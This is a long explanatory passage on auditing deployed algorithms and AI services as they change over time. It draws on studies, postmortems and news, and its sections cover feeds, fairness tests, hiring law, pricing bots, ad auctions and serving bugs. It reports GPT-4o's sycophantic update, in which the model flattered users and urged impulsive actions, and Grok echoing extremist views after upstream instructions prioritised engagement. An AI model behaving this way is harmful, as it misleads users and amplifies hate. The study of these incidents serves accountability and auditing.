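A change to an algorithm during a study can cause as many problems as one after it. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook with its owner, Meta. They gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the ranked one. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the chronological feed showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed.

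But Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures, to the ranked feed around the US presidential election. Some of them pushed down untrustworthy news. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the earlier paper had not reported these changes, even though they altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment. Using another dataset from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election.

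A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set to 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8 without them. The ordinary ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but 22% less instead of 41%. This adjustment is too large, because the changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy content, and they note that a surge of election misinformation might have masked part of the drop.

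Outsiders cannot do the calculation properly because Meta has not published what most of the changes did or when they applied. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes twelve of them, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped write. One demoted posts in proportion to the likelihood, as estimated by Facebook's systems, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another applied to posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook switched off the voter fraud measure on 30 November and the hate speech measure in early December, then restored both after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The control group's feed therefore changed at least twice before the experiment ended.

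Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They had also warned in the paper that a different ranking might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

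The random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people had in those three months. It cannot support claims about Facebook's ordinary ranking, though Meta had used the research to argue that its platforms have less political influence than many people assume. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could deliberately improve its ranking while researchers are watching. They give no evidence that Meta did, and the election is enough to explain the change, but they point out that platforms register nothing in advance, although the researchers had to register their plans.

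### The GPT-4o update that lasted a weekend

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model, and by Friday everyone had it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

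An auditor of GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have tested the old model on the Wednesday before the update, the new model on the Saturday, the new model with different instructions early on the Monday, and the old model again on the following Wednesday, all under the same name. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

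Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test liked it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later suspected that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

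Repeating an audit after every change would therefore not have been enough in this case, because nobody had written the relevant test. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch.

### Testing repeatedly without false alarms

Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a test wrongly flags a fair system as unfair 5% of the time. An auditor who applies it to fresh data from a fair system every month has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues repeated a conventional test this way on credit, census and insurance data in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), and in some settings the false-alarm rate exceeded 50%. Making each successive test stricter lowers the rate, but the auditor then takes longer to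 detect real unfairness.

Chugg and colleagues replace the series of tests with a continuing bet against the system's fairness. For the fraud score, a simple version works like this:

1. Start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Pick one tenant and one homeowner at random. Before looking at the results, bet half the money that the tenant is the one who gets a visit.
3. If only the tenant gets a visit, multiply the money by 1.5. If only the homeowner does, multiply it by 0.5. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
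4. Repeat with new pairs, and declare the system unfair if the money ever reaches 20.

In symbols, each round multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_{\text{tenant}} - Y_{\text{homeowner}})$$

where *Y* is 1 for a visit and 0 for none, and the stake λ is 0.5. If the office visits both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely and the bettor gains nothing on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The auditor can look at the result after every pair, for as many years as the system runs, and the risk of a false accusation stays at or below 5%.

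Now suppose the office visits 3% of tenants and 1% of homeowners. The chance that only the tenant gets a visit is 0.03 × 0.99 = 2.97%, and the chance that only the homeowner does is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.97%. The money tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 560 pairs.

The full method adjusts the stake after each round and can bet on either group. It also works when the model changes during the audit. When Chugg and colleagues swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 rounds, the bettor's money began to grow, and the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit. The conventional test often exceeded that limit, even with the stricter correction. But the method guarantees detection only if the gap between groups persists once it appears, so it might miss an office that treated tenants badly for a month and then stopped.

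*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of bet to check whether a language model still behaves like the version an auditor certified. The auditor sends the same prompts to both versions and scores each answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier rounds how to bet on the difference in scores. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes too small to matter.

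They tried this on three openly released models, after training some copies further to undo their safety training. Among the altered copies of Meta's Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of the least changed ones within 2,000 answers, and needed only hundreds of answers for those that had changed more. When a model had not changed, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

The test requires only black-box access, but it needs the certified version for comparison. Three of Facchini's four original models were no longer available in the same way a year later, so an auditor should save a large set of answers on the day of certification. The auditor must also choose which behaviour to score, and a test for toxicity could easily have missed GPT-4o's flattery. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the betting approach to many streams of data at once,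 which would suit an auditor watching several groups or behaviours.

### Did the update make things fairer?

To show that a gap between groups has narrowed after an update, an operator can keep the old model, run both versions on the same new cases, and subtract the old gap from the new one. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, found that this comparison can mislead. Even if a model treats two groups identically, a random sample will usually show a small difference in one direction or the other. These errors cancel out over many samples if the auditor records their direction, but not if the auditor records only the size of the gap, because every error then counts as a positive number.

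In one example, the old model correctly flags, say, 50% of fraudulent claims in both groups. The new model flags 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With samples of 2,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second, the audit will measure the old model's gap as about 2 points on average instead of zero. It will therefore report an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Repeating the audit over ten periods and averaging the results removes about two thirds of the random variation but none of this error, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

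Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits of regularly updated models and counted how many reached a firm conclusion about whether the gap had changed by more than half a point. With one standard method of calculating the margin of error, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion and 3 a wrong one. With another method, which gave margins of the same width, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were reports of a reduction that had not happened. Under each method, the remaining audits were inconclusive, which is less satisfying for an operator but safer.

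A gap can also narrow because the better-treated group now fares worse. An auditor can show whether this happened by reporting each group's rate before and after the update, as Ceross and Zhu recommend, along with the smallest change that would count as real.

### Approving changes before they happen

A regulator could avoid some of this work by agreeing in advance on the changes an operator may make. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this arrangement. The model's owner gives the auditor a random sample of the model's current decisions and announces the class of models that might replace it, such as all neural networks of a particular design. The auditor then estimates the current statistical parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive decision. The auditor must also find a model in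 the announced class whose gap is as close as possible to the current one. A more demanding version requires finding every model in the class that matches the current gap.

Their main result is that the difficulty depends on how flexible the announced class is. Learning theorists usually measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible combination. Ajarra and Basu define a measure that is never larger, the SP dimension, which treats combinations as equivalent if they discriminate between the groups in the same way. The auditor can find a suitable model if and only if the SP dimension is finite. The number of decisions needed is then at least proportional to

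$$\frac{\text{SP dimension}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither version of the audit is possible. Real neural networks have a fixed size and a finite VC dimension, but it can be very large.

The theory assumes that the owner describes the class of possible updates honestly and then stays within it. It also assumes that the sample represents the people the new model will score. It guarantees only that updates preserve the audited property, so a new fraud model could have the same gap between tenants and homeowners as the old one and still flag completely different households for investigation.

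Regulators already use change plans. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan when it seeks approval. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. They do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the initial one.

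A plan for the fraud score might let the office retrain the model every January on the previous year's closed cases, using the same facts about each household. Before the new weights took effect, the office would score all 100,000 households with both versions and keep the old weights if the visit rates for tenants and homeowners differed by more than one percentage point. The office could follow this plan because it controls the model. If it rented a language model instead, the provider would have to be bound by the plan too.

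### New York's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

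This condition depends on the date of the audit, not on whether the tool has changed. If a provider replaced the model behind a hiring tool the day after the audit, the employer could keep relying on the old result for almost a year, provided the city still regarded it as the same tool. An employer that used a simple formula and never changed it would still need a new audit every year.

Facchini instead recommends a new audit whenever there is a retirement notice, a redirect, or a change in the technical fingerprint that comes with a model's responses. For this to work, every response should identify the model that produced it, and the operator should store that information with the exact prompt. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the original files from 2025 had survived.

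Version records will still miss some changes. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose while the model name in its responses stayed the same. An operator therefore also needs to run a fixed set of test cases regularly. Richter and colleagues' method suits this well, though proving that a provider has secretly swapped a model is harder than noticing that its behaviour has changed.

An inspector can check a yearly audit deadline without understanding the software, and a scheduled audit can catch a change that nobody announced. Even so, New York City has struggled to enforce its yearly requirement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state's Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how it handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. A duty to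 re-audit after every change would be harder still to enforce, because the city would first have to find out about the changes. A yearly audit makes more sense as a backup to that duty than as a replacement.

Some operators can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy of the weights. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1, so an investment fund with its own hardware could still be running the model that Facchini audited in September 2025. The fund would miss later improvements, and it would still need a new audit if it started receiving very different pitches.

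## Services built from many interacting programs

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book that cost $35.54 second-hand. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains why. Eisen, a biologist whose lab needed the book, kept reloading the page and noticed a pattern in the prices. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

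Eisen's figures are consistent with these multipliers. On one day both prices were nearly $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By evening bordeebook's had risen to $3,536,675.57. Dividing that price by 1.270589 gives about $2,783,493 for profnath's price. Dividing again by 0.9983 gives about $2,788,233 for bordeebook's earlier price, $4,740 more than profnath's.

Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after *n* rounds a starting price *p*₀ had become

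$$p_n = p_0 \times 1.268^n$$

At one round a day, the price doubled about every three days. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. If the two programs had continued from there, the price would have returned to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

A reader of either program alone would not expect this. Against a rival who always charged $40, profnath's program would have charged $39.93 and bordeebook's $50.82. Both rules made some commercial sense. profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a markup. The prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook's multiplier had been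 1.001, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

The fifth premise of the case for disclosure is that the disclosed program is the whole service. Someone with all of profnath's code would still not have known what profnath would charge.

### Pipelines, suppliers and markets

How hard it is to get the missing programs depends on who runs them. In a pipeline, one organisation runs several programs in sequence, as X does with the dozens of services behind its feed. Suppose the welfare office's fraud score flags 3,000 households, half of them tenants and half homeowners, in line with their shares of all claimants. The office can visit only 2,000, so a scheduling program picks the nearest ones. If tenants tend to live closer to the office, they might get 1,300 of the visits and homeowners 700. An audit of the score alone would miss this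 difference, because the score flags both groups at the same rate. But the office runs both programs, so it could disclose both, and a court could order it to.

In a chain of suppliers, each company has code that the others can't see. One might maintain the address register, another compute the score, and a third own the computers that run everything. The booksellers may have been in this position too. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers use third-party software to set rules such as always charging $1 less than their rivals. A seller who uses such software knows the rule but may never have seen the code. An auditor would need every company in the chain to cooperate, and a dispute over which of them is responsible gives each a reason to refuse.

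In a market, independent programs affect each other without anyone having designed the combination. The two booksellers' prices could spiral without the sellers having a contract or even knowing about each other. Amazon ran the site but had not chosen either multiplier. The $23.7 million price resulted from the interaction of two programs, so no organisation could have published a single program responsible for it.

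### A job advert that reaches fewer women

Online advertising is a market of this kind. Each time a user opens a page, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. In the simplest version, the platform shows the highest bidder's advert.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women use a site. An employer bids 2 cents to show a job advert to any of them. A retailer bids 3 cents for 500 of the women because they have bought household goods before. The retailer wins those 500 auctions and the employer wins the rest. The job advert reaches all 1,000 men but only 500 women, so two-thirds of its audience is male.

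The employer's rule treats everyone the same, the auction picks the highest bid, and the retailer's program might use only past purchases, not sex. Someone who had all three programs would still need to know who had bought what to predict whom the employer would reach. The employer could reach everyone by bidding more than 3 cents, but only if it learned that it was losing these auctions and could afford to win them.

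In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found a similar pattern with a real advert for careers in science and technology. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries, targeting men and women over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%.

They tested several explanations for why fewer women than men saw the advert. Women who saw it clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time against 0.131%), so Facebook could not have been responding to a lack of interest among women. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The gap was not limited to countries where women had less education or were less likely to work.

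The remaining explanation was price. Facebook suggested that advertisers bid about 5 cents more on average to reach women, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. Data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on its adverts were more likely to buy something than men who did, which would justify higher bids. An algorithm that tries to spend an advertiser's money efficiently will show the advert to more men because they are cheaper to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, and more men than women saw the advert each time. On Instagram, men also clicked more often, so price may not have been the only cause there.

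Lambrecht and Tucker doubt that publishing the code would have helped regulators foresee this result, since it would probably have shown only an algorithm designed to minimise advertisers' costs. They also tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the advert because US law against employment discrimination does not allow a job advert to exclude either sex.

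Lambrecht and Tucker never saw Facebook's algorithm or the other advertisers' bids, and they describe their evidence about competition as suggestive. Ali, Korolova and colleagues support that evidence with an experiment in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They ran identical adverts on Facebook, aimed at the same audience, and changed only the budget. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw the advert when the budget was very low, and less than 45% when it was high. This is what would happen if women cost more to reach and an advertiser with a small budget kept losing the auctions for them.

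But Ali and colleagues found a second cause. Facebook's auction considers both the bids and how relevant Facebook expects an advert to be to each user. To test whether Facebook judged relevance from the picture, they ran adverts with stereotypically male and female images made more than 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, yet Facebook still delivered the adverts differently depending on the hidden image. Its software must have been classifying the pictures, because viewers could not have reacted to them. In the most extreme cases among job adverts with identical targeting, those for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female.

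This could explain part of Lambrecht and Tucker's result too. Their click figures show that women were interested in the science advert, but Facebook may have wrongly predicted from its picture or text that men would be more interested. An auditor with access to Facebook's model could check for this mistake by running the model on the advert. To test the effect of competition, the auditor would need a record of other advertisers' bids.

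### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that this problem is a general one. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of getting a positive outcome:

$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

Here *p* is a person's chance of the outcome, and *D* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the people *u* and *v* differ in ways that matter for the task. For a job advert, two people with the same qualifications have *D* = 0, so they must have the same chance of seeing it.

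Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified. The employer fairly bids for each of them with probability 0.8. They have very different shopping habits, so a retailer may also fairly bid for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Beth with probability 0.2. If the retailer wins whenever both bid, the job advert appears only when the retailer stays out:

- Ana sees it with probability (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32.
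- Beth sees it with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64.

Beth is twice as likely as Ana to see the job advert, although both advertisers followed the standard. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, there are decision rules that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete, whatever method the platform uses to choose between them. The theorem does not imply that every combination is unfair. For example, if the retailer bid for Ana and Beth with the same probability, the job advert would reach them equally often.

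Programs that look unfair separately can also form a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot safely establish whether it is fair. *Accountable* procurement rules that certify each program separately would lead to approving some unfair systems and rejecting some fair ones.

They also offer a repair, in which the platform first picks an advertiser at random and then asks only that advertiser whether to bid. If the two advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Beth each see the job advert with probability 0.4. Ana sees the retailer's advert with probability 0.3 and Beth with probability 0.1, which is still fair because the gap between them has shrunk. But a platform that depends on advertising would not welcome the repair, because it now shows Ana no advert 30% of the time, up from 8%, and Beth none 50% of the time,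 up from 16%.

Another option is to change how the auction responds to bids. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) points out that when every slot goes to the highest bidder, small differences in bids can cause large differences in which adverts people see. If the employer bids 2 cents for everyone and the retailer bids 2.01 cents for Ana and 1.99 for Beth, Ana never sees the job advert and Beth always does. If the auction instead chose the winner at random, with odds that changed gradually with the bids, Ana and Beth would have almost the same chance of seeing it.

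### Three bugs around an unchanged model

Similar problems arise when the programs belong to one service and everyone involved wants it to work. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published the following month, attributes the decline to bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

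One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the bug affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

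When the rate was 0.8%, an auditor who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance of missing the bug. In practice the chance could have been higher because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that handled a request was likely to handle the follow-ups too. An auditor who asked all 100 questions in one conversation might have found nothing wrong or received poor answers throughout, depending on the server.

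Another bug was a faulty setting on one type of server, which occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The last was in a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and other code picks one of the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely words. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden this. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary.

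An auditor who read Claude's model weights would have missed all of these problems, because they were in the systems around the model. Reading Anthropic's own code could have revealed the routing error if the auditor also had the server settings. It would have helped much less with the compiler bug, because the source code specified the right operation and the compiler translated it incorrectly. Even running the code could mislead an auditor, because the bug came and went depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were switched on.

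Anthropic had access to the whole system and still took weeks to find the causes. Its quality tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at the conversations where the problems had occurred.

### Old instructions added upstream of Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers users' posts on X, began producing extremist replies, and in some called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to a program upstream of the bot. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added outdated instructions to those the bot received. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

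xAI found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. An extract reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer, lists three. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful opinions already in the thread.

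xAI said that the language model had not changed and that no other service using it was affected, so an auditor who compared the weights from 6 July and 8 July would have found them identical. An auditor who read the bot's current instructions would also have missed the problem if another program added the old instructions later. xAI deleted the old instructions and published the new ones on GitHub. The published instructions show what the bot is supposed to receive, but readers would need the complete text that reached the model to know whether anything else had been added.

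The model mattered too, since a different one might not have followed the same instructions. xAI's statement is the only detailed account of the cause, and the company had an interest in blaming a stray update. But the explanation is specific, and the experiments it describes are the right kind of test because they changed the text around the model while keeping the model fixed.

### Routers and agents

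Many AI services now consist of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name referred to a group of models in ChatGPT and a router, a program that selected which model would answer. Fortune (2025) lists the variants in OpenAI's documentation, including fast models and slower ones that reasoned at length before answering.

The router failed almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the router was down for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

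A service's error rate can rise without any change to its models. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. A fast model gets 2% of the easy questions wrong and 30% of the hard ones, while a reasoning model gets 5% of the hard ones wrong. If the router sends every easy question to the fast model and every hard one to the reasoning model, the service's error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%. If the router breaks and the fast model answers everything, the rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%.

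Routing can also depend on the subject. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could switch models when a conversation became emotional or sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router chose a model separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. An auditor who tested only everyday questions could have missed the model that answered people in distress. Routing can also differ between customers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan.

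AI agents extend the service beyond the provider's own models. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing actions and calling other software. *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) describes using OpenAI's models for work that spans code repositories, databases and other companies' services.

The welfare office might have an agent check flagged claims. The agent looks up a household in the address register, asks a mapping company whether two addresses are in the same building, and passes its notes to a second agent that writes to the claimant. If the mapping company treats two neighbouring flats as one, the second agent may wrongly accuse a tenant of claiming twice. Both agents followed their instructions, and the mistake is in the mapping company's database, which the office doesn't run and can't inspect. The first agent may also query the mapping company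 for some households and not others, so a list of components drawn up before the run may be incomplete.

### Recording how a decision was made

One response is to keep records that follow a decision from program to program. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, along with the organisations involved. They compare this to tracking goods through a supply chain. For one visit by the welfare office's investigators, the record might contain:

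- **Address register:** three moves, the latest entered on 3 March by a landlord.
- **Fraud score:** one late form, version 12 of the weights, a score of 1.1.
- **Configuration:** a threshold of 1.
- **Scheduler:** selected for a visit on 9 May because of the distance from the office.

If the landlord had only renumbered the flats, an investigator could trace the mistake to the register without reading any code. The office could then search its records for every other household whose move the same landlord had entered, and cancel their visits. In Anthropic's case, a record of which server handled each request would have helped engineers connect the complaints to the routing error. In xAI's case, a record of the full instructions the model received with each post would have been useful.

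Singh and colleagues describe two ways of collecting this information. Programmers can write the recording into each application, which keeps the records short but captures only what somebody thought to include. The operating system or cloud platform can instead record all data that passes between programs. This is less likely to miss something, but it produces an enormous number of records and still can't capture why an employee made a choice.

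The difficulties grow when data crosses from one company to another. Companies have to use compatible formats, agree on how long to keep the records and decide who may search them. The records may themselves contain personal data or trade secrets. They could also make companies liable for harm, which gives companies a motive to leave things out, so auditors need a way to check that nobody has altered them. A regulator may want far more detail than a claimant, who may only want to know which organisation made the mistake. Singh and colleagues describe these as problems still to be solved. Their paper proposes such records but does not measure how well they work or what they cost.

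Records of past decisions also cannot replace tests of the assembled service. End-to-end testing means giving the whole service an input and checking the final result, such as who gets a visit, not just who gets a high score. The auditor has to decide which result matters. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of college admissions, where a student may care about getting into at least one college with enough financial aid. Testing each college's admissions separately would not measure that result. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

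End-to-end tests can still miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed human and automated code reviews as well as end-to-end tests. The bug arose from how several components worked together, and only in these idle sessions. Many Anthropic employees were also using different versions of the program from the public's, according to InfoQ (2026).

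InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 uses of other tools, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. The symptoms closely matched those Anthropic later explained, although its post-mortem did not confirm all of her claims. Her logs could show that the service had changed, but Anthropic needed its own records to trace the decline to three separate changes.

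To interpret such logs, an auditor needs a map of the components and the connections between them. Bekavac and Mayer's audit produced one for X's feed, including its dead ends. A map also helps a reviewer decide which code to read together. When Anthropic later tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the March bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was a single, known bug, but the result suggests that AI reviewers can find faults between components if they have the code on both sides. But somebody has to keep the map current, and a map of one company's programs will not include its competitors'.

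In a market, the platform is usually best placed to keep the records, since Facebook receives every bid and Amazon could see both booksellers' prices. Sellers can also limit the damage without knowing what other programs will do. Eisen noted that neither bookseller's program had a sanity check. If bordeebook had capped its price at $355.40, ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, a climb from $134.97 would have reached the cap in the fifth round.

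## Proving that the audited program is the one that runs

When Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2016, the US State Department gave out 50,000 immigrant visas a year by lottery. Its program grouped applicants by country of birth, put each group in random order and accepted people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspected that the department secretly favoured certain people. Winners also risked reprisals from anyone who took a visa as a sign that they had collaborated with the United States.

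Publishing the code would not have settled the matter. Kroll explains in an essay that such a program draws its random numbers from the state of the computer, which may include the time of day, disk and network activity, and mouse movements. That state no longer exists when a reviewer arrives, so the same code run on the same applicants picks different winners. The reviewer also can't tell whether the announced list came from a single run. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone could have run the program many times and kept the result they liked.

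The sixth premise of the case for disclosure is that the disclosed program is the one that runs. This would be false if an official ignored the lottery program and typed in the winners by hand, even if the published code were complete and correct. It can also be false without any bad intent. Many US jurisdictions require certified software on voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used uncertified updates to get bug fixes or new features.

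### A lottery that anyone can replay

A program can calculate all its "random" choices by a fixed method from one starting number, called a seed. Anyone who runs the program with the same seed and list of applicants will then get the same winners. But whoever picks the seed can try millions of them in private until a friend wins.

A cryptographic commitment helps to prevent this. It works like a sealed envelope, and a simple version is

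$$c = H(k \,\|\, m)$$

Here *m* is the file to be sealed, *k* is a long random number called the opening key, and the bars mean that the two are joined end to end. *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string. The department publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *k* secret. Nobody can work out *m* from *c*, and the department cannot find a different file and key that produce the same *c*. When the department later reveals *m* and *k*, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The key matters most for short secrets. If *m* were a single digit and there were no key, anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched.

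Suppose ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9, are competing for one visa.

1. The department publishes commitments to its program, to the numbered list of applicants, and to a secret number it has chosen, say 7.
2. At a public ceremony, somebody rolls a ten-sided die and gets 5.
3. The program adds the two numbers and keeps the last digit. Since 7 + 5 = 12, applicant 2 wins.
4. The department opens its commitments. Anyone can check them, run the program, and get applicant 2.

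Every applicant has a 1 in 10 chance as long as either the die is fair or the department chose its number at random and kept it secret. Fixing the result would therefore take collusion between the department and whoever runs the ceremony. The department also has to commit to the list before the roll. Otherwise, it could see the 5 and then move a favoured applicant to position 2. A real lottery would need a much longer seed, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that applicants could add their own random numbers on the application form.

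Public randomness would also have helped against a fraud that Kroll and colleagues mention. An employee of the association behind Hot Lotto, an American lottery, installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. If the winning numbers had depended on dice rolled after ticket sales closed, the employee could not have known them in time.

### Proof without opening the envelope

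The department can't open its commitment to the list of applicants, because many of them don't want anyone to know they applied. It can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

In a common illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that he can't tell apart. A friend wants to convince him that the colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them to her again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours were the same, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

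Proofs about programs rely on random checks too. The prover records every step of the calculation and encodes the record so that one wrong step corrupts a large part of it. If a step is wrong, a modest number of checks at random positions will almost certainly find an error. The prover also adds random numbers to keep the checked parts from revealing the secret data. In most modern versions, the prover derives the positions from a hash of the encoded record, and it can't control the hash's output. The proof is then a file anyone can check later.

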